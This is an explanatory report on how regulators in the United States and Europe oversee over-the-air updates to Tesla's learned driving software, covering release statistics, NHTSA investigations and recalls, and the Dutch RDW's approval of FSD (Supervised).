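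The average in Tesla's dossier, about one major collision per 8 million kilometres with FSD, can be used to estimate how large the first group must be. If a new version doubled that rate, engineers would expect 18 major collisions over 72 million kilometres instead of 9. If they decide in advance to halt the release at 15 or more, they will halt a version with an unchanged collision rate about 4% of the time and catch a doubling about 79% of the time. For simplicity, these figures assume that engineers know the old rate exactly and count only assisted driving.

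A first group of 1,000 cars, each covering 40 kilometres a day with the system on, would take almost five years to drive about 72 million kilometres. A group of 100,000 would take 18 days. The larger group would show sooner whether the new version is worse, but if it is, about nine major collisions will have happened by then that the old version would have avoided.

Larger faults show up much sooner. To detect a tenfold increase, engineers could halt the release after two major collisions within 2.8 million kilometres, a distance that 10,000 cars cover in a week. This rule would halt a harmless version about 5% of the time and a version with the tenfold increase about 86% of the time. A small first stage can therefore protect customers against a very large fault, but it can't rule out a doubling of serious crashes.

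### Faster signals and their weak link to crashes

Makers can get answers sooner by counting more frequent events. The table applies the same calculation to several of them. The death rate is the Dutch national rate, and the other rates are for driving with FSD in North America and come from Tesla's dossier. Hard braking means slowing at 3 metres per second squared or more.

| Event | Average distance between events | Distance needed to detect a doubling | Time for 1,000 cars at 40 km a day |
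|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 207 million km | 1.9 billion km | 128 years |
| Major collision | 8 million km | 72 million km | 5 years |
| Minor collision | 2.7 million km | 24 million km | 20 months |
| Automatic emergency braking | 46,000 km | 410,000 km | 10 days |
| Hard braking | 920 km | 8,300 km | 5 hours |

In practice, the last two tests would take longer. The calculation assumes that events are independent, but emergency braking comes in clusters. In Tesla's data, the daily counts varied 3 to 13 times as much as independent events would.

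A bigger problem is that a change in these events may not mean a similar change in crashes. On local streets, Tesla's cars braked automatically in an emergency 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, but they had only 40% fewer major collisions. Manually driven cars had one major collision for every 344 emergency brakings, while cars using FSD had one for every 94. FSD may avoid many of the harmless close calls that trigger the brakes in manual driving, and more of its remaining crashes may be of a kind that emergency braking doesn't detect. Whatever the reason, an engineer who judged safety by emergency braking would overestimate the benefit.

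Driver takeovers are also common, and they depend on both the car's mistakes and the driver's patience. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that some driving behaviours improved with each update and others got worse. Screens in their office showed the distance between interventions, which one employee said "would go up and down like the stock market". Changes in the drivers or roads may have caused some of that movement. But if their account is right, the company's own measure did not improve steadily from version to version.

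A maker could check whether hard braking predicts collisions by comparing its past releases. If versions with more hard braking on a type of road later had more collisions there, a rise in hard braking would be a good reason to pause the next release. A fall would still be weaker evidence of safety, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake. The maker would also have to repeat the check after a major change to the model, since the new one may fail in different ways.

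Shadow mode also produces data quickly, but engineers can't use it to measure a crash rate. Software that isn't controlling the car can't cause a collision, so crash-free kilometres in shadow mode provide no information about $\lambda$, and engineers can't add them to $n$. They can count the moments when the new version would have braked later than the driver did, but to estimate how many would have ended in a crash, they need to simulate what other road users would have done next. They also can't measure how well people will supervise the new version, because those people have not yet experienced how it drives.

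## Tesla in the United States: software updates as recall remedies

FSD (Supervised) drives from camera images alone, without radar, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two neural networks in Tesla's remote-driving feature, one that identifies occupied space around the car and another that detects objects. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". These documents establish that FSD is a learned, camera-based Level 2 system, but not whether it uses language or written reasoning while it drives.

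NHTSA investigates how cars behave on the road, and its powers don't depend on the type of model driving them. Its Tesla cases therefore show how American law would treat a post-sale change to any learned driving system, including a vision-language-action model (VLA).

### When an update has to be a recall

Under self-certification, Tesla needs no permission to sell a car or to send it a new driving model. On 3 September 2026 it put its first Cybercabs, self-certified taxis without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Updates to cars already on the road get even less scrutiny. Federal law forbids a maker from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires, but no official tests how well the updated car drives.

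A carmaker that finds a safety defect, meaning a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries, must report it to NHTSA, normally within five working days. It must also notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. The carmaker must file a recall even if an over-the-air update can fix the defect in minutes, but it doesn't have to file one for an update that improves an already acceptable system.

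The line between a recall and an ordinary improvement is fairly clear for a wiring fault but much less so for a learned model, because a retrained version may correct many dangerous mistakes at once. Suppose a new version halves the number of times a car drifts towards a closed lane at roadworks. The maker should file a recall if the old rate was unreasonable, but the same software is an ordinary improvement if the old rate was tolerable. The maker judges this first, usually with data that nobody else has.

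NHTSA can challenge the judgement afterwards. In its investigations of FSD, it asks Tesla to explain each relevant update, give the expected and actual reduction in the problem, and state whether it will file a recall. If Tesla won't, it must give its technical or legal grounds. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA also asks about changes planned for the next 120 days. This gives the agency some advance notice of new software, but not a right to approve it.

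Filing a recall matters even when the software is the same as in an ordinary update, because it produces a public description of the defect, formal notices to owners and regular counts of repaired cars. It also commits the manufacturer to a specific fix, which NHTSA can check if crashes continue. Without a recall, owners may never learn that their old software was dangerous.

NHTSA finds many possible defects through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. It issued the current version, the third amendment, in April 2025, and the amendment took effect on 16 June. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, manufacturers must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if it happened on a public road, the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off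 an airbag. Crashes involving a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user also count, according to Mondaq.

Mondaq reported that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make the requirements permanent through a regulation. In May 2026, the agency sought approval to reinstate the reporting for three years in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

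Crash reports can arrive too late to help when updates are frequent, since the car involved may already be running a different software version. By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

Since 2023, California has required manufacturers that add a partial-automation feature through an update to give owners a notice of what the feature can and cannot do. The wording of that requirement may not cover a retrained version of a feature the car already has, even if the new version drives quite differently.

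NHTSA's recent Tesla cases include fixes on both sides of the line:

| Subject | Cars | Did Tesla file the fix as a recall? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver attention with Autopilot | 2,031,220 | Yes, in December 2023 | Inquiry into the remedy apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | No | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations with FSD | 2,882,566 | No | Preliminary evaluation, apparently still open |
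| Remote driving by phone | 2,585,000 | No | Closed in April 2026 after six updates |
| Loss of power steering | About 376,000 | Yes, in early 2025 | Closed in June 2026 |

In the one conventional case, voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards made the power steering heavier, and Tesla recalled the cars and fixed them remotely (Quartz, 2026). The other four cases concern what automated functions do or how people supervise them, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix has worked.

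### The Autopilot recall

Recall 23V-838 covered every Tesla in the United States with Autopilot, which combines traffic-following cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. The defect was in how Tesla kept drivers attentive, not in the driving model. The case therefore shows how NHTSA examines a software remedy, but not whether retraining a model corrects a bad manoeuvre.

Investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). They set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault, the car was using FSD or the evidence was unclear. The other 467 fell into three groups, and all three groups appeared again among cars that had received the remedy:

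| Type of crash | Before the recall, January 2018 to August 2023 | With the remedy installed, up to spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver's steering cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on | 111 | 5 |
| All three | 467 | 20 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 139 metres in five seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 90 metres to stop from that speed. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

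These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so their crashes are strong evidence that a driver could pass the checks without watching the road. Because the sample includes only crashes, it can't show how often attentive drivers prevented one, and it provides little evidence about Autopilot's overall crash rate.

NHTSA discussed its concerns with Tesla from October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December. Tesla did not agree with the agency's findings but accepted that it would add warnings and alerts, Electrek (2024) reported. The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

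| Problem | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers didn't notice that Autosteer had gone off | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull. If the driver's steering then cancels Autosteer, cruise control also stops and the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold |
| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers could still use it there |
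| Drivers stopped paying attention soon after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | The number depended on whether a cabin camera was available |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla installed the update quickly, remedying 1,821,966 cars, or 90%, by its first quarterly report on 1 May 2024 and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few owners would have had to visit a workshop. But these figures only count cars that received the software and don't measure whether drivers became more attentive. They almost certainly include cars whose owners never turned on the single-pull option, since Tesla left it off by default.

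NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the filing. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites the 20 new crashes and the agency's own preliminary tests. Engineers at its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The test doesn't cover cars with a working camera, but some of the recalled cars had no cabin camera.

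The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the first four and a half months after the filing is between four and five a month. This drop isn't a reliable measure of the remedy's effect, because many cars had the remedy for only part of that period, reports can arrive months late, and the count was preliminary. The crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every case of the problem, but not whether it prevented half of them or almost none.

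NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly distances driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. Investigators could then compare crash rates in the two groups over the same weeks, as a manufacturer can during a staged release. Owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who delay, but the comparison would still be far better evidence of the remedy's effect than a count of crashes or installations.

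Tesla had also sent out two updates that were not part of the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes in which cars lost grip on wet roads, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left them out, since both seemed to address problems that the agency had raised before the recall. The separate updates also make it harder to judge the recall's effect, because any fall in wet-road crashes in 2024 could have come from the recall, the separate wet-road update or drier weather.

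Unlike a replaced part, a software remedy can also change after the maker has reported it as complete. Tesla, for example, had altered the sensitivity of one attention check by May 2024. With a learned driving model, later retraining could even bring the defect back unintentionally. This would not show up in the completion count for the first repair, so the maker would have to repeat the tests for the original defect on every later version.

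The inquiry appears to have no published outcome more than two and a half years after it opened. Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) links the decision to California's threat to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days over misleading advertising. NHTSA had also criticised the name for suggesting that drivers were not in control. The change doesn't remove Autopilot from the two million cars in the recall.

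The same question about a remedy has come up with Waymo's driverless taxis. In November 2026 CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining a software fix to 2,895 vehicles for violations around school buses. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix.

### Warnings in glare, fog and dust

Low sun can wash out a camera image, and fog or dust can hide the vehicle ahead. A Level 2 system can't always see through these conditions, but it can detect poor visibility and warn the driver early. Tesla developed software to do this when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. It sent the software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to existing cars by update.

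NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

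A late alert can be useless even to an attentive driver. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a driver at 100 kilometres an hour needs a warning at least 3.2 seconds before reaching a stationary car. A driver who sees the car may brake without an alert, but glare and fog can impair the driver's vision too.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order on 27 June 2024, and the next day it began developing an update to the detection system. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA finished the preliminary evaluation almost a year later, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

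That gap prevents even a simple before-and-after comparison. If two more cars crashed in low sun, investigators would need to know whether each had the new software before they could use the crashes to judge it. The FSD version number may not be enough, since what an update can do may depend on the car's computer and cameras.

Tesla estimated that the newer detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. An earlier warning could change a crash without preventing it, so the update might have prevented fewer than three. By the same estimate, it would not have affected the other six. Tesla made the estimate itself, after the crashes. Investigators could check it by running the old and new software on recordings of the nine crashes and comparing when each version would have warned the driver. They could repeat the test on recordings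 of similar scenes that engineers had not used to develop the update.

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The number of cars rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, according to the document that opened the new stage (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Six more crashes are under review, and an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). If NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla doesn't recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force it to (Marquette, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, 2026).

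On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla its next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with questions close to those an engineer would ask about any update to a learned system. The agency asks which cars and FSD versions have the new capability, and whether each car in a crash had it. It notes that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed and how versions compare in poor visibility. If Tesla has kept results for the same scenes across versions, NHTSA could look for failures hidden by an improved average.

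The letter also asks how often Tesla's detectors are right and wrong, and at what threshold they act. Such a detector typically scores each view and warns the driver when the score passes the threshold. Suppose cars encounter 10,000 patches of glare, 100 of which blind the cameras. With a low threshold, the detector warns the driver in 95 of the dangerous cases and 900 of the harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it warns in 70 dangerous cases and 90 harmless ones. Most owners would prefer the higher threshold because it removes 90% of the needless warnings, but it misses 30 dangerous cases instead of five.

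NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections, needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, including any effect on missed hazards. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it, and tests of the driving model alone would not reveal that risk.

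Other questions from NHTSA concern what Tesla knew and what it told customers. The agency requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. It also lists 15 public statements and asks whether they are accurate, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", written in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sun. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when the sun is low.

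Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, so the definition of a regression and the error counts may never become public. No recall appears to have followed by early December.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a second investigation of FSD, into traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD on entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seemed to have stopped correctly and then moved off while the light was still red. Other drivers reported that FSD had turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or gone straight from a turn-only lane.

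Tesla can reply that a Level 2 driver remains responsible for obeying the law, and NHTSA accepts that. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no fair chance to intervene. A driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to pull away, and at a busy junction the car may be in the path of traffic within two seconds. If that is too little time to intervene, the system can be defective even though the driver was legally responsible.

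Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but the agency's public account doesn't explain how. A map correction could fix that junction but leave the same mistake at every other junction with a similar layout, while retraining might help at all of them. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the software and map versions in each incident and for an account of what FSD does when its map and cameras disagree. The answers could show whether Tesla corrected the map or retrained the system.

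By the time of that letter, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. News of the investigation probably prompted some owners to report older incidents, so the increase doesn't show that FSD had got worse in two months. NHTSA also asked for the distance driven each month with FSD on and off. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to provide the distances and related usage data. The two sides then held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency doesn't appear to have closed or upgraded the case since.

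### Six updates and no recall

The remote-driving case ended more quickly and without a recall. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature lets an owner move a car a short distance through a car park while watching and controlling it from a phone. NHTSA opened its inquiry in January 2025 and eventually counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. The crashes mostly involved parked cars, parking gates and short bollards, and nobody was hurt.

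NHTSA describes how Tesla changed the software during the inquiry. In two crashes, snow had covered the front cameras and the car had not detected this. Tesla released two updates on 15 January 2025 to detect blocked cameras and two more later that month to detect blockages that the system still missed. After a car drove into a gate arm at a garage exit, an update on 6 February added the network that determines which space is occupied. In November, Tesla added detections from the separate object network. The owners of all affected cars received all six updates.

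NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. Owners had used the feature millions of times, so 159 incidents amount to at most about one in 12,600 uses, although some owners surely did not report minor damage. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

Closing the case on those grounds is reasonable for a feature that moves cars slowly through car parks, but it doesn't establish whether the updates worked. NHTSA's closing summary doesn't give incident rates from before and after each update. The two January updates followed within days of the first pair, which suggests that the first attempt at detecting snow was incomplete. Tesla could test the final version on recordings from all 97 crashes and from ordinary drives in snow. This would show how often the software still missed a blocked camera and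 how often it stopped the car from moving when the view was clear.

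## Tesla in Europe: approval before release and monitoring after it

American owners had used FSD (Supervised) for years before NHTSA opened its current investigations. In the European Union, Tesla needed a public authority's permission before releasing it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave permission on 10 April 2026 for the Netherlands alone, and member states are due to consider on 15 December whether to extend it to the whole EU. Because Tesla keeps changing the software, regulators also have to decide which later versions to examine.

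### The rules for assisted driving and for updates

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the normal requirements for "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2. The driver must be able to overrule the system at any time. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and give increasingly urgent warnings if not. An approval authority examines the maker's documents and safety processes, and the system must pass tests on a track and public roads. After approval, the maker must report safety-critical incidents and send the authority performance reports at least once a year, according to Electrek.

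UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates, requires a carmaker to hold a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures and records it uses to prepare, check and distribute updates. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The regulation also provides for a software identification number, which represents all the software relevant to one approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and look up which software versions it covers.

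The maker first judges whether an update affects an approval. If it doesn't, the maker documents why and may release the update. If it does, the authority has to amend the approval, with or without new tests, or issue a new one. The identification number has to change only if the update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same number can drive differently.

Suppose Tesla retrains its model to handle Dutch cycle crossings better. The cameras, functions and speed settings stay the same, so Tesla might submit the update to the authority only if it judges that the earlier test results no longer cover the car.

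FSD also does things that Regulation 171 doesn't allow. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The maker must explain the conflict and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. An authority can then grant provisional approval for its own country, and other member states may recognise it. For approval to cover the whole EU, the member states must vote and the European Commission must then decide.

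That decision would affect more than Tesla. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, points out in its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that Article 40 would oblige the Commission to start adapting the rules. In this case, the Commission would have to propose changes to Regulation 171.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because it leaves AI in approved vehicles mainly to vehicle law. It does not itself require a separate check of a driving model before an update. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight.

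### What Tesla asked for

Tesla argues in its Article 39 dossier that a neural network trained on human driving is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This is only partly convincing, because ordinary code can limit a car's speed or cornering whatever the network outputs. Tesla itself later reduced how far drivers could let the system exceed the speed limit.

The dossier contains five requests for exemptions:

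| What Tesla wanted the system to do | Main evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres on highways without asking drivers to hold the wheel | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manual driving | Comes from North America |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes | Also comes from North America |
| Start manoeuvres even when it has detected an inattentive driver | Attention warnings in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes | Counts only inattention that the car detected |
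| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving | Doesn't test whether drivers can correct a mistake in a hard turn |
| Exceed the speed limit to match traffic | At or below the typical speed of nearby traffic in 98% of high-speed cases | Compares the car with other drivers, who may be speeding |

The North American evidence is a problem because RDW said in April that the American version of FSD is "NOT comparable" to the European one. That difference partly answers ETSC's question about whether RDW took NHTSA's investigations into account. But if it makes American crashes weak evidence about the European version, it makes crash-free American kilometres equally weak evidence. A consistent assessment would establish which parts of the two versions are alike and use both the good and the bad evidence about those parts.

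### What RDW tested

RDW spent over 3,000 hours across more than 18 months testing the system on tracks and public roads in Europe, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. Test conditions included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. It checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

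RDW compared the test cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have FSD. This removes much of the advantage a new car would have in a comparison with an average one. RDW's comparison also provides far more independent checking than an American update receives before release.

Still, 1.8 million kilometres is too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. Manually driven Teslas in North America had about one major collision every 3.2 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet would have a 57% chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without one. The case for equivalent safety therefore depends heavily on the test runs and on events more frequent than serious crashes.

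Tesla reports two sets of European tests. In the first, its engineering drivers covered nearly 1.3 million kilometres in eight countries with no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance", a count that excludes any collision Tesla attributed to another cause. In the second, cars repeated fixed routes in six cities, and Tesla scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crossings. The cars passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical, but at that rate a driver who goes through two roundabouts a day would see a failure about every six weeks.

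On most types of road, the engineering cars' automatic emergency braking activated at least 70% less often than that of customers' manually driven Teslas. On local streets it activated slightly more often, with 37 events in about 87,000 kilometres. Tesla says this estimate is imprecise because the distance was short and the cars ran a mix of software versions, spanning the change from version 13 to version 14. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that some of the evidence for the approved version came from earlier software.

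RDW's conclusion changed slightly between its two public explanations. In April it wrote that continuous driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe as" them. The later wording is closer to the legal test, which requires only equivalent safety. RDW didn't explain the change. It described a comparison with Teslas without FSD, which doesn't directly support either statement about other makers' systems.

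Emails that Reuters obtained raise doubts about how closely RDW examined updates. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill and argued that an RDW inspector didn't need to travel to witness tests for which Tesla had its own reports. RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to go far into the technical side and wasn't challenging how Tesla prepares its updates.

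A separate audit under Regulation 156 may have covered the update process, so the exchange doesn't prove that RDW skipped a required check. But because the system changes so often, its updates deserved at least as much attention as the first version.

### Monitoring after approval

RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and may investigate further or impose measures on the company. The frequency matters because one yearly report could combine many software versions. At September's pace of about a million kilometres a day, a monthly report would cover about 30 million kilometres across Europe. RDW has not said publicly whether the reports list collisions and distance driven separately for each version. It would need that breakdown to spot a release that is worse than the others.

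In June RDW said that Dutch customers had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", a record too short to establish the risk of death. By late November it said that no relevant incident had required it to intervene since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The later statement allows for relevant incidents in which RDW decided not to act. Tesla had counted six collisions away from highways in Europe by July, EVWire (2026) reports. To make its record meaningful, RDW would need to publish its definition of a relevant incident and the number of collisions it reviewed.

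Repeating the original assessment for every version would be impractical. RDW's 1,000 test runs over 18 months come to about 55 a month. At that pace, a version that customers use for two months would get about 110 runs, and even if it passed them all, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. RDW could focus its testing on situations where Tesla's comparison of the old and new versions had found regressions, but only if Tesla had to hand over that comparison.

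### Speeding and the update that followed

The European system had two functions that could take the car above the speed limit (Claims Journal, 2026). Speed Offset let the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the limit, and Contextual Max Speed adjusted the car's speed to the surrounding traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended that member states vote against the system unless Tesla removed the speeding function, according to Just Auto. In September, ETSC called on governments to reject both functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

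Tesla replied that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, InsideEVs reports. An Estonian official gave a similar reason for approving the system despite concerns about speeding. That makes the driver responsible for breaking the limit, but it doesn't reduce the danger. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old maximum margin allowed 75 km/h. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 55 km/h in 38 metres. Starting from 75 km/h, the same driver would still be travelling at about 66 km/h after 38 metres.

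Germany said it would support approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the margin to 10%. Tesla requested changes, and RDW approved them at the beginning of November, as Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) gives the details of the update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | FSD (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
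| Largest margin above the speed limit | 50% | 10% |
| Margin when the car starts | No automatic reset | 0%, until the driver raises it |
| Other speed functions | Available | Off by default |

The changes are sent over the air to Teslas with Hardware 4, the company's fourth-generation computer. RDW assessed the update and concluded that it would not harm the car's driving or have unintended effects. RDW kept the existing approval document because the approval still applied under the same conditions, and informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval. If the software identification number also stayed the same, an inspector could not tell from that number alone whether a car had the new speed limit.

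The process worked here, but the update was easy to assess because engineers can check a 10% cap in the code and confirm it by trying to set 11%. A retrained driving model has no single setting to inspect, and RDW has not published a comparable account of how it assessed one. The cap only partly meets ETSC's objection, because drivers can still tell the car to exceed the legal limit.

In Europe, Tesla now also requires drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour and gives attention warnings earlier, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The Netherlands sent the Commission a revised list of changes on 10 November. According to a Commission letter that the article describes, all the parties involved still considered technical changes necessary before approval across the EU. Member states will therefore vote on a different version from the one RDW approved in April,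 and they need evidence about that final version.

### Whether drivers keep watching

The changes to driver monitoring respond to what may be the hardest objection to answer, that a better driving model can make supervision worse. Drivers who often have to correct a car have a reason to watch it, but as the software improves, they make fewer corrections and get used to not being needed. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that driver monitoring can reduce this effect but can't eliminate it.

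Evidence from simpler systems supports the concern. Reagan and colleagues, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, followed 20 drivers for four weeks in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). Drivers whose cars could centre themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning, for example by using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The study was small and the system was much less capable than Tesla's, but a test that lasts an afternoon can't detect this kind of change over time.

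In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system had contributed to two fatal crashes. Its head, Jennifer Homendy, said that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Some European countries already allow BlueCruise on motorways, and RDW cites its approval under Article 39 as a precedent for Tesla's. Regulators could also reasonably cite BlueCruise as a reason for caution, since the crashes show how drivers may behave with hands-free systems.

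RDW replies that Tesla's monitoring is strict. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel immediately. The system warns an inattentive driver and becomes temporarily unavailable if the inattention continues. RDW says drivers therefore can't read a newspaper at the wheel.

That example concerns visible inattention, but monitoring a driver's eyes and hands may not detect that their mind is elsewhere. ETSC also asked whether the driver needs one hand ready or both, and how the car responds to someone holding a phone. RDW doesn't answer these questions in its public explanations.

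Of 513 million lane changes, 2.5%, or almost 13 million, came shortly after an attention warning. Tesla presents this low share as evidence that drivers stay alert. The number of inattentive drivers could be higher than the warnings suggest, because a monitor that misses distraction gives fewer warnings. The measurements also come from the North American monitoring system.

In another study, Tesla found that drivers using FSD on highways had 67% fewer fatigue events than those driving manually. The system may make driving less tiring, or its warnings may keep people alert. Tesla didn't control for time of day, so the difference could also reflect when people choose to use the system. Even if FSD does help drivers stay awake, they may not be ready to intervene.

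In Europe, Tesla recorded drivers' glances before the car crossed a lane line, and over 90% of the drivers made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a side mirror. These drivers were Tesla's own trained test staff, and customers may check less often after months of uneventful lane changes.

The exemption for inattentive drivers makes this gap more important. If a driver looks down at a message and receives a warning, the car could still begin to overtake under the exemption Tesla requested. Tesla can argue that cancelling a necessary lane change might also be dangerous, for example when a lane ends, but this argument is weaker for an optional manoeuvre, which the car could postpone until the driver looks up.

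Researchers could measure supervision directly by testing owners when they first receive the system and again after several months. On a closed track, the car would occasionally drift towards a row of soft barriers, and researchers would record how quickly each driver intervened. A comparison group without the system would show how much of any change came from using it. Repeating the test after a major update would show whether drivers supervise a smoother version less closely.

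### Ice, the name and the evidence

Nordic authorities also questioned how the system would perform on icy roads. RDW replied that it had tested in extreme weather, but didn't say how much of that testing was on ice. A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops from 80 km/h in 31 metres once the brakes act. If ice reduces braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 165 metres, so the driving model has to recognise the surface and slow the car long before a junction.

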